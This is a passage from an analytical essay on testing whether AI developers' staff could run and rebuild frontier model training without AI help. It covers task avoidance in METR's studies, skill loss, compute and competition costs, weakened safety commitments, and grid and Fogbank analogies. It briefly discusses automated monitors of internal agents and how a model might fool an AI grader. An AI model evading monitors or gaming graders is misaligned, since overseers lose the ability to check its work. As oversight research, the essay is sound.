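Suppose a developer had to filter a billion documents. A person who judged one every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 350,000 working days. Engineers would instead write a cruder filter, perhaps one that looks for repeated phrases and banned sites, and check a sample of the results by hand. They might do that quite well, but they would not know how much worse the new filter was until they had trained a model on the documents it let through.

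A planner with two days is therefore likely to stop at level 3 of the withdrawal boundary and leave the filters and graders running. That is enough for the run claim, but this single decision leaves several components out of the test of the rebuild claim.

#### The tools

The tasks where AI helps most also tend to take longest without it. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some background and access to the cluster, and Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two to three days. A planner choosing tasks for a two-day test would leave this one out because it might not fit.

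The rejection might not hide a weakness. Anthropic's estimate of two to three days implies that its engineers could have found the fault themselves, and a run claim that allowed a week for repairs might still be true. But the company would lose the chance to check whether the estimate is still right. The estimate reflects how long such work took when people did it regularly, so it becomes less reliable with each year that they don't do it.

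Staff would also not need to reproduce some of the work that AI does. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's public service by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. No test could include four years of work, but this work could be left out because the service ran before the fixes existed. Anthropic gives them as an example of work that would not have happened without AI. A fair test of serving would require staff to keep the service at a stated level of reliability, which might be lower than today's.

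Chip code is similar. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting program was and does not carry over to real training. Even so, staff working by hand would probably produce slower code that still works. A test that checks only whether training runs would count that as a pass, so the claim has to include a limit on the run's computing time.

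How much monitoring staff would have to take over depends heavily on what else the developer withdraws. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents ran at a time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and that an automated monitor screened every action before it took effect. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people. If a person needed ten minutes for each flagged record, reading them all would take more than 400 people working full time. But if the test withdraws all agents, there is nothing left to monitor. Staff would have to take over this work only if the developer kept older agents running but withdrew the models that monitor them, a combination planners could easily overlook.

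Watching a training run is a different job, which a company would need to do with or without agents. Chan and colleagues describe it as tricky because engineers rely on rules of thumb and intervene during the run. They add that there is little data on how well AI helps. We therefore don't know whether the job would be hard to do without AI, and the only way to find out is to include it in the test.

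### METR's experiment and the tasks it lost

Programmers in METR's experiment avoided tasks that they might have had to do without AI. This avoidance spoiled the experiment, which was not designed to study it.

In its first study, with data from February to June 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR (2026) describes a second study, begun in August 2025 to follow the effect over time. Its 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The developers described each task, taken from their own projects, before starting it, and METR then randomly allowed or disallowed AI for that task. The developers recorded how long each task took.

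This time the ten returning developers were about 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new developers were about 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include no effect. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the study lacked the people and tasks that would have shown it.

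Some developers stayed out of the study. A growing share said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even though METR was paying them to work on tasks they had chosen. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

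Further tasks were lost after the random assignment because some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed.

METR paid $150 an hour in the first study and $50 in the second, and says the lower rate probably contributed to the avoidance. Based on interviews and surveys, it thinks the main reason was higher expectations of AI. Because pay fell as the tools improved, the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

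Leaving out a few tasks can greatly distort a result. Suppose an engineer has ten tasks that each take two hours with AI. Without AI, eight would take two and a half hours each, and the other two would take 20 hours each.

All ten tasks: 20 hours with AI, 60 hours without

Without the two long ones: 16 hours with AI, 20 hours without

If she submits everything, her work takes three times as long without AI. If she holds back the two long tasks, it appears to take only 25% longer. Every measurement in the second case is accurate, but a manager who relied on them would badly underestimate the slowdown.

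The first study found that these developers were on average faster without AI in early 2025, so a developer who dislikes doing a task without AI may still be able to do it. But whether an engineer can't do a task or only doesn't want to, the task is missing from the reconstitution test, and nobody knows afterwards which reason applied.

### How a company could lose the same tasks

Imagine that a developer asks the leads of eight teams, one for each row of the table, to suggest tasks for a day without AI. Each lead knows which task would be hardest to do without AI, and some suggest it anyway. Others choose a task that fits into a day and that they can sincerely defend as typical of their team's work.

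Suppose each of the eight leads has a 40% chance of leaving out their team's hardest task. That is the middle of METR's range, although METR counted developers who held back at least one task and did not ask whether it was their hardest. If the leads decide independently, the chance that the test includes all eight hardest tasks is 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%. On average, about three would be left out.

The test may also attract volunteers who still write code by hand at weekends, while engineers who hate working without AI may miss it because of a deadline. If staff run out of time on some tasks, the report may list those tasks as incomplete, or it may give results only for the tasks they finished.

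Later tests can make this worse. Even an honest planner who starts from the previous list will be tempted to replace the tasks that nobody completed, because they took a whole day and produced no result. If planners dropped 40% of the remaining hard tasks before each test and never put them back, eight hard tasks would shrink to about five in the first test, three in the second and two in the third. The developer would see its completion rate rise and might think its staff were improving.

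But a company's test differs from METR's study in several ways, most of which make it less vulnerable to staff leaving work out. METR's developers were volunteers who gave up at most $50 an hour by declining. Employees are salaried, and their manager can choose who takes part and which tasks they do. The volunteers also chose issues from their own open-source projects, and nobody else knew which ones they had held back. In a company, other people know that the data filters exist and can ask why the test skipped them. Working without AI for a single day is also much less of a burden than doing half of one's work that way for months, and some engineers would enjoy it.

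Engineers may have more reason to hold tasks back from a reconstitution test than METR's developers had. METR's developers might still have been allowed to use AI on a task they submitted, and many held tasks back anyway. Engineers in a reconstitution test would know they couldn't use AI. Managers can assign tasks, but they usually have to ask engineers which ones matter, and the engineers who know best are the ones who would have to do them without AI.

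METR's volunteers were also experienced programmers who had learned long before coding agents existed. Staff who joined an AI company more recently may have more reason to avoid the test.

METR is considering changes to its method, including giving every developer a fixed task or running shorter, more intense experiments for higher pay. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but expects that more of them would then refuse to take part. A company can impose fixed tasks more easily than METR can, which suggests that much of the loss is avoidable if someone other than the participants chooses the work. METR's study shows that programmers select tasks in this way, but nobody has measured how strongly employees of a frontier developer would do so.

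### Whether a routine coding test would miss the skills that fade first

Suppose the test keeps one task from every component, but each task is ordinary programming. An engineer has to write a program that removes duplicate documents, or add a field to a log. She has done such things before, knows what the result should look like, and can confirm that it works with a short automatic check.

Evidence on people learning with AI suggests that these may be the wrong tasks. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. They found, as quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, that using AI impaired conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, and brought no significant average gain in efficiency. An engineer weak in all three skills could still write a short program for a familiar purpose, but she would struggle to fix a training run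 that failed inside code she had never seen.

Shen and Tamkin studied whether people acquire a skill, not whether experts lose one. Their result applies most directly to new staff, and to experienced staff whenever they have to learn a replacement system. That probably happens often at a company that ships as much new code as Anthropic does.

The evidence about experts is less direct. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reviews research on automation going back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies" of automation. Studies in several fields link long use of automation to weaker vigilance and less ability to recognise abnormal patterns. The review also cites research in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They became distant from the code they were reviewing and found even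 simple problems hard to locate and fix. A routine coding task hardly tests the ability to notice and understand such problems.

An engineer working without AI might lack several different things, and testing for each requires a different task. She might be out of practice, having written data loaders for years but none since last winter. She might never have learned to diagnose a failed run, because an agent has diagnosed every one since she joined in 2025. Or she might be an excellent engineer who has never read the scheduling program that agents wrote in the spring, and would need time to understand it despite her skill.

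A routine coding test is good at detecting lack of practice, and may be the best test for it, since writing code is what some staff have done least. But lack of practice is also likely to be the easiest of these problems to fix, perhaps with a few days' work. Learning to diagnose a failed run takes much longer, and coding practice doesn't teach an engineer what is inside a program she has never opened. So a developer could fail a routine coding test despite being reasonably well prepared, or pass it despite being unable to fix its own training system.

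That ranking is a judgement. No published study has followed engineers at an AI company to see which skills they lose first or how quickly they regain them. People who learned to debug by hand may keep the ability for years, as many people keep a language they no longer speak every day.

Engineers' skills may also not have faded much yet. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude judged the results itself, but if the trend is roughly right, people were still handling most such problems late in 2025. A developer that tested diagnosis now would probably find that many of its engineers could still do it, and would have a baseline for measuring any later decline. If it started with routine coding and added diagnosis only years later, it could not tell whether a poor result was a recent loss or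 had been there all along.

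## Compute cost and the move to small-scale tests

Even a developer that picks the right tasks needs enough chips to run them. A test in which engineers debug by hand mostly takes up their time, but testing whether they can rebuild AI without AI help requires training a model, which takes an enormous amount of computing.

### What a full rebuild would consume

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. No public estimate appears to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. The trend does not reliably predict any one model's compute, since Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

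Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula for turning operations into dollars. They assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining and rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour. At the cheap end of both ranges, repeating Grok 4's run would cost:

5×10²⁶ ÷ (9.89×10¹⁴ per second × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 400 million chip-hours

400 million × $1.50 ≈ $600 million

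At the high end, the test would cost about $2.8 billion. Even at the better speed, finishing in a month would take some 560,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the test would occupy almost a third of them. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently because the model spends much of the time producing attempts, so a recipe with a lot of reinforcement learning would cost more than the formula gives. Evaluation would add to the total cost.

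The experiments before the final run usually cost more than the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that the final runs of the models it released took 9.6% of that. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

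A rebuild would not have to repeat all of those experiments, because staff would remember which ideas had worked. Denain and Wu make a similar point about competitors, who could copy a frontier result for a fraction of the original cost once they knew how it was done. A rebuild from a known recipe might cost little more than the final run. But at level 4 of the withdrawal boundary, the strictest level, staff would need new experiments to replace the AI filters and graders. This makes level 4 the most expensive and gives a developer a financial reason to choose a weaker boundary.

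### How a budget removes the hard components

In the ten-component example from the discussion of misleading drills, suppose each of the eight easy components costs 1 unit to test and each of the two hard ones costs 16, for a total of 40 units. If executives approve 20% of the full cost, the planner has 8 units, which is enough to test all eight easy components but neither of the hard ones.

A planner who wants to cover as many components as possible will start with those that need the least compute, even without fearing failure or knowing which components are hard. Covering 80% of the components with 20% of the compute needed for all of them looks like good management. Unless the planner gives up some easy components, the first hard one enters the test only when the budget reaches 24 units, or 60% of that total.

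A developer could get round this by saving units from one year to the next. With 8 units a year, it could test the easy components in the first year, one hard component with the combined budgets of the second and third years, and the other with those of the fourth and fifth. Every component would then have been tested once, but the earliest results would be four years old and nobody would have tested the components together.

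A fixed budget can also make tests more partial without anyone deciding to shrink them. If a developer's first test uses 20% as much computing as its final training run, and those runs then grow fivefold a year, the same amount of computing will equal 4% of the final run in the second year and 0.8% in the third. A manager who renewed the same budget each year would probably think the test had not changed. Cheaper chips would slow the decline in the test's share, and a company could avoid it by letting its test budget grow with its training budget.

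The expense would matter even to a rich company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The filing does not separate training from research, so outsiders cannot tell what a final training run cost. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending has since risen to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone.

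Anthropic runs all its work on one shared pool of chips and says customers want more computing than it can supply. In the first half of the year, it earned about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar it spent serving customers. If extra capacity sold at that average rate, a test that took $100 million of computing away from customers would reduce revenue by about $680 million. The loss would probably be smaller, because additional customers may pay less than the average and the test could use chips taken from research instead. Still, an executive deciding whether to approve the test is likely to consider an estimate like this.

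### Hard parts that are cheap to examine

Cost and difficulty are linked for data filters, because staff can judge a filter only by training a model. They aren't linked for other work, though the price list is based on the assumption that they are.

An engineer could spend an afternoon explaining to an examiner what an AI grader rewards, how a model might fool it and which answers a fixed program could check instead. This requires no training run, but it could be among her hardest tasks if an agent designed the grader. She could also diagnose a past failure from its saved logs, or read a scheduling program that agents wrote and predict what would happen if half the machines became unavailable. Both exercises take little or no compute. None of these exercises would show that she could build a replacement, but they would show whether she understands the system at all.

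Some expensive work is also fairly easy. Once the recipe is settled and the software restarts failed jobs automatically, most of a long training run is waiting.

If one of the two hard components in the example needed 1 unit of compute instead of 16, the planner could include it in place of an easy one without using more compute. The chance of a pass would then fall from 85% to about 35%. A planner limited only by compute would have no reason to refuse the swap, but one worried about the result would have a strong reason. An embedded evaluator could tell these two pressures apart by checking whether the omitted components needed a lot of compute or were only difficult.

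### What appears only at scale

A small-scale rebuild, in which staff train a small model on perhaps a few hundred chips, can show a good deal, because the team still has to collect data, write the training code, get it running and produce a working model. Developers also rely on small runs in their own work, using scaling laws, formulas fitted to small models, to predict how a large one will perform. A team that correctly forecast its small model's results would show real understanding.

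Hardware failures are the clearest example of what a small-scale test leaves out. The best public count is still in Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models. During 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, the run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of the stops and attributed about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The unplanned stops came about once every three hours, or once every 2,100 chip-days (a chip-day is one chip running for one day).

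At that rate, a two-day test on 100 chips has about a 91% chance of running without interruption, while a cluster of 100,000 chips would be interrupted every half hour. The rate is old, and newer chips may fail more or less often, but no frontier developer appears to have published a comparable count for a 2026 model. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on a company podcast, reports OpenAI's staff saying, in discussing GPT-4.5, that failures were much more common when a generation of hardware was new. A test on a cluster that engineers have been fixing for a year would therefore be easier than the first run on a new one.

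A developer could pay for a full-scale test and still learn little about its engineers, because size alone would not make the test hard. Meta's software handled nearly all the interruptions to Llama 3's training, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times in 54 days. At that rate, a two-day test at full scale would have had about 15 unexpected stops, but only about a one-in-ten chance of one that needed much human work.

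Finding rare software faults takes a long run as well as many chips. During the GPT-4.5 run, a bug in PyTorch, the widely used open-source library that the training code relied on, caused errors between once every 100 and once every 1,000 training steps. At the lower rate, a trial of 100 steps would miss the bug about nine times out of ten. According to Deciphr AI's notes, when the team voted on the likely cause, the right answer got the fewest votes, and a single fix then cleared up several problems that had seemed unrelated. The run claim depends on this kind of diagnosis, which a short test would probably never have required.

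Coordination also changes with scale. GPT-4.5 needed more chips than OpenAI had in any one cluster, so the team had to spread the run over several and change how it kept track of the training state. The team began preparing about a year before the run, with scaling studies and large trial runs, but some parts of the model still scaled in ways it had not expected. A rebuild on one small cluster would not require training across clusters and could not reveal these unexpected scaling problems.

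### Retraining GPT-4 with five to ten people

In the same podcast, which OpenAI released in April 2025, chief executive Sam Altman asked how small a team could retrain GPT-4 using everything the company had learned since. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, guessed five to ten people, which might suggest that a rebuild is now easy.

That guess is not evidence about work without AI, because nobody asked the team to imagine giving up AI assistance. It also depended on having OpenAI's existing training systems, which staff would have to write again under the rebuild claim. And it was about engineers in early 2025. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about once a month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so the habits behind the guess may already be out of date.

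The remark does suggest an affordable test. Epoch AI estimates that training Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took 1.6×10²⁵ FLOP, similar to GPT-4's training compute. A run of that size would cost roughly $20 million to $90 million under Denain and Wu's formula, at most 1% of the about $9 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research and development computing in 2025. A developer could ask a small team to retrain a model of that class without AI help, on thousands of chips, from raw data to a finished network.

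Such a test would leave out most of the reinforcement learning, environments and AI graders that later models depend on, so it could show at most that staff can rebuild a model of 2023 quality. The rebuilt model could still be useful to a developer that distrusted its newest systems, because none of those systems would have helped to make it.

### Restarting a power grid

Electricity grid operators have faced this problem for decades. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to run their pumps, fans and controls, so they cannot start by themselves after a total blackout. Operators therefore pay certain stations, called black-start units, to stay able to start alone, for example with a diesel generator or the water behind a dam. Those units energise a line to the next station, and operators gradually add more stations and customers.

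North American reliability rules require operators to test each black-start unit at least once every three years, with the unit cut off from the grid. Operators must also verify the overall restart plan at least once every five years, but they can do this by computer simulation instead of a live rehearsal.

Texas came close to needing its black-start plan in February 2021, when extreme cold shut down power stations across the state. The grid's frequency stayed too low for more than four minutes. If that had lasted nine minutes, many more generators could have disconnected to avoid damage. A joint inquiry by the federal energy regulator and the body that writes the reliability rules found that most of the 28 black-start units in Texas had outages or other problems during the freeze. Testing the units one at a time could not reveal that the same cold and gas shortage would disable many of them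 together.

Operators avoided the blackout, so nobody knows whether enough units would have started. On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal did lose their whole grid, and operators had restored the transmission network in both countries by early the next morning. That is some evidence that a plan tested in pieces can work. But the operators could draw power from France and Morocco, while a developer that suspected every available model would have no comparable outside help.

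The grid case supports testing in parts when a complete test would do serious harm. Most AI developers have a weaker reason for partial tests, since a full rebuild would be expensive but would not cut off anyone's power. The Texas freeze also supports withdrawing AI from several teams at once.

### Tests between a toy model and a full rebuild

Several test formats cost far less than a full training run and keep some of its difficulty. The table compares four of them with a hypothetical final run of 60 days on 100,000 chips. The interruption estimates use Llama 3's rate, and all figures are illustrative.

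| Format | Size | Share of the final run's chip-days | Unexpected interruptions | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small rebuild | 1,000 chips for 14 days | 0.2% | 7 | Faults that arrive in quick succession |
| Short run at full scale | 100,000 chips for 2 days | 3.3% | 95 | Faults that take weeks to appear |
| Restart from a checkpoint | 100,000 chips for 6 hours | 0.4% | 12 | Writing the training system |
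| Injected faults | 5,000 chips for 3 days | 0.3% | 7, plus the planted ones | Faults that nobody thought to plant |

The small rebuild and the injected-fault test have about the same number of ordinary interruptions, because the total depends only on chip-days. Interruptions come more often on a larger cluster. An engineer has about two days to deal with each one before the next on 1,000 chips, and half an hour on 100,000 chips.

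In a restart from a checkpoint, staff load a saved copy of a partly trained model and continue training it. The developer already knows how the original run went from that point, so it can check whether the restarted run learns at the same rate. The restart is one of the few tests that need little compute and have a clear right answer. Starting from a late checkpoint also lets staff deal with the problems of a mature run without repeating the weeks of training that led up to it.

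In a short full-scale run, the software will probably handle everything that goes wrong. Injecting faults addresses this weakness. Someone outside the team could make one chip return slightly wrong sums, put a batch of duplicated documents into the data or change a grader so that it rewards long answers. The team would have to notice the problem, find its source and fix it. The test should use a copy of the system, since a planted fault in a live run could ruin a model that customers are waiting for. Planners can imagine only some faults, and few would have thought of a bug in PyTorch's addition, but they could widen the range by recreating faults from real incidents.

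All four tests together would use about 4% of the final run's computing. If final runs take a tenth of a company's spending on research and development computing, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the tests would take at most 0.4% of that spending. The short full-scale run could require little extra computing, because developers already carry out large "derisking runs" before they commit to a final one and could do one of these without AI assistance. This would take more staff time and could delay the launch.

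The cost of computing is a good reason to expect partial tests of the rebuild claim, but it does little to justify leaving diagnosis or large-scale failures out of a test of the run claim. None of the cheaper formats can show how good a finished model would be after months of decisions by people working without AI. A developer that uses only these formats can fairly say that its staff could keep a large run going, but it would still have to train a model to the end to show that they could rebuild one.

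## Competition and the time a full test takes

Smaller test formats need fewer chips, but engineers still have to spend days or weeks on them while rival companies keep working with all their AI tools.

How much work the company loses depends on what the engineers do during the test. An engineer who spends a week writing a data filter by hand, when the company already has one, adds nothing to the next model. If she does her normal job without AI, the company loses only the output that AI adds. That is about three-quarters of her usual output if AI makes her four times as productive, as staff at Anthropic estimate. Staff can test the run claim this way, by practising on a training run that the company needs anyway. A test of the rebuild claim mostly duplicates existing work. Either test delays a release only if the release can't go ahead without the people taking part.

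Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. One of them, a start-up founder, said that AI companies want to beat each other and that "holding a model back is expensive", because they must show investors growing revenue. But of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected developers to keep models that can do AI research for their own use. The most common reason, given in 12 interviews, was to avoid helping competitors. If developers do this, they will compete partly through the models they use internally, and a month without AI help could hurt a developer even if it delayed no release. The sample was not random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

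### What a few weeks are worth

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score for each model. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and mid-2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

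Suppose a developer is about to release a model that would lead for seven weeks, and a four-week test of the whole company delays the release by four weeks. If the rival's next release stays on schedule, the model leads for three weeks instead of seven, a 57% reduction.

The same delay looks much smaller in index points. Epoch AI puts progress at the frontier since April 2024 at about 15 points a year:

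Two weeks: 15 × 2/52 ≈ 0.6 points

Four weeks: 15 × 4/52 ≈ 1.2 points

For comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points in 2026. The leading companies are so close together that a delay can change which of them is ahead but barely affect what customers can do. How much a company loses from the delay of a full test therefore depends on how much it gains from being first.

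Both calculations assume that a four-week test sets the company back by four weeks. The delay might be shorter, since a training run that has already started can continue while staff work on the test. The seven-week figure also refers to single models, and a company stays in the lead for longer if its next model replaces its current one.

If a developer lost four weeks to a test each year and its rivals lost none, it would be about 3.5 points behind its own trend after three tests. Executives who approved the first test might reasonably want to scale back the third.

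The pressure to cancel a test comes mainly from the nearest competitors, which for an American company means other American companies about to release a model. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI. A two-week test would not close that gap, so Chinese competition is a weak reason for an American executive to cancel one.

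### Why a small team costs much less

The table compares four formats for a developer with 1,000 research staff. The figures are illustrative and count all the time spent on the test as lost.

| Who takes part | How long | Person-weeks | Share of a year's staff time | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Four weeks | 4,000 | 7.7% | Work that takes months |
| Everyone | Two working days | 400 | 0.8% | Work that takes more than two days |
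| Ten people | Six months | 260 | 0.5% | Whether all teams could cope at once |
| Six people | Four weeks | 24 | 0.05% | Work that takes months, and whether all teams could cope at once |

A 1,000-person company loses less output when ten people work without AI for half a year than when everyone does so for two days. The other 990 keep their AI tools and can keep the next release on schedule, unless the ten include engineers whom every launch depends on. Those engineers may be the people a developer would want for a rebuild.

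Competition is therefore a good reason to keep the team small, but not to shorten its test. Cutting the ten-person test from six months to two days would save 256 person-weeks, or half a percent of the year's staff time. If a developer did that and blamed competition, readers would have reason to suspect another motive, such as fear of the result.

Testing a small team cannot reveal a shortage of experts across the company, so the developer could also run the two-day test of all staff. Together, the two tests would take 1.3% of a year's staff time.

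### Shorter, smaller, later or never

A developer under pressure can shorten the test, staff it with fewer people, postpone it or skip it. Each choice weakens the evidence in a different way.

Shortening a test removes the longest tasks, including much of the diagnosis that staff find hardest without AI. Using fewer people keeps those tasks, and the result is sound if the developer claims only that the tested team could do the work. The test becomes partial if the developer still claims that the whole company could do it.

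Postponing a test does not change what it covers, but the last result gets older while the company's systems change. A manager can defend each postponement by pointing to the next launch, and there is always one coming in a field where the lead changes about every seven weeks. A fair rule would be to count a test as skipped if the company has not run it by the time the next one is due.

A developer that never schedules a test has no earlier one to drift from, so "they will not bother" is a rival prediction.

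Developers have a legitimate reason to prefer shorter tests, because the results of a long test can be out of date by the time it ends. Anthropic (2026) says it supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models make biological weapons easier to build. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A six-month rebuild test could similarly produce results about a training system that the company had already replaced.

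### How other promises changed

No developer has a reconstitution test to weaken, but several have changed their other safety tests and promises while competing.

Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The company removed that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay until it matches them. A company that usually leads for only weeks could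 seldom be sure of the lead that the first situation requires.

The policy explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME, in a remark Semafor quotes, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

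In its announcement, Anthropic also gives reasons other than competition: its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements alone. It considered defining those requirements in a way that would make them easy to meet, but decided against this because it would undermine the policy's purpose.

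Drift requires the claim to stay the same, but Anthropic withdrew its claim in public and gave its reasons. The revision shows that a race can weaken a commitment, but it is evidence against drift. Similarly, in October 2024 the company decided to reassess its models after six months' worth of improvements made since pretraining, instead of three. It said the shorter interval had pushed teams to run frequent evaluations at the expense of thorough ones. Testing less often can allow more thorough tests, so not every cut is evidence of drift.

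OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time. The clause permits an adjustment but doesn't show that OpenAI has made one. A company that followed all four conditions would again be changing its claim openly.

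In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had built more automated evaluations so that testing could keep up with more frequent model improvements, some of which didn't involve a major new training run. It said experts would continue to use "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measured the right things. Little of a reconstitution test can be automated, because its purpose is to watch people work.

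Outside testing before a release comes closer to drift. Field and colleagues note that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4 in 2023. By July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting days with a new model instead of the weeks they once had (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and they reached its request limit too quickly to run large or thorough evaluations before the release. A company can truthfully say that independent experts tested its model even if they had three days instead of three weeks.

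The article gives no explanation from the developers for the shorter access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side". He attributes the short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks to this. Larger tests also need more computing, so competition is only part of the cause. The testers are anonymous and the article does not say how many complained, so it can't show how common the problem is. Still, a reconstitution test run just before a launch would face the same deadline, though a developer could largely avoid this by holding the test at another time of year.

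### Delays that developers accepted

Later in 2026, Anthropic accepted a delay that competition had seemed to rule out. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits human values and intentions. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident caused the decision. Pretraining moved from November to January, and Amodei wrote that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays" (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if the company has not made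 enough progress by January.

The six-week delay is longer than the four-week test in the calculation above. It equals 86% of the median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index, or about 1.7 points of progress. Amodei called it significant given the fierce competition among American companies, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Anthropic had also listed its shares only 11 days earlier, so it had new investors to answer to. After this, a frontier developer will find it hard to argue that it could never spare a few weeks for a test.

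OpenAI has also accepted delays and extra computing. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It now runs monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that its new safety requirements slow releases.

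These delays differ from a reconstitution test in how much they disrupt work and what the company gains. During its six-week delay, Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring work. The reports give no indication that they will give up AI help. The delay also gives the company better protection, while a test would provide only information, which might be unwelcome.

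Business Today reports that Anthropic is experimenting with another measure, which does take AI away. For 14 days after the company trains a more capable model, staff may not use that model to improve future ones, except for safety work. During that time, capability researchers work at roughly level 1 of the withdrawal boundary, with every model except the newest. Amodei wants the law to require a restriction of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. The restriction is weak evidence of what people can do unaided, but it shows that a developer will sometimes withhold its best tool from its own researchers.

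It is uncertain how long such restraint will last. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported in August that neither company was stopping, although the frontier developers had all signed a "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of these efforts would depend partly on market pressures.

### Fogbank

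An American attempt to remake a lost material shows how practice on a hard component can give way to more urgent work. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines. The work required Fogbank, a material the government had last made in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that few records of the process existed and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The only old production facility that remained was a pilot plant for making small test quantities.

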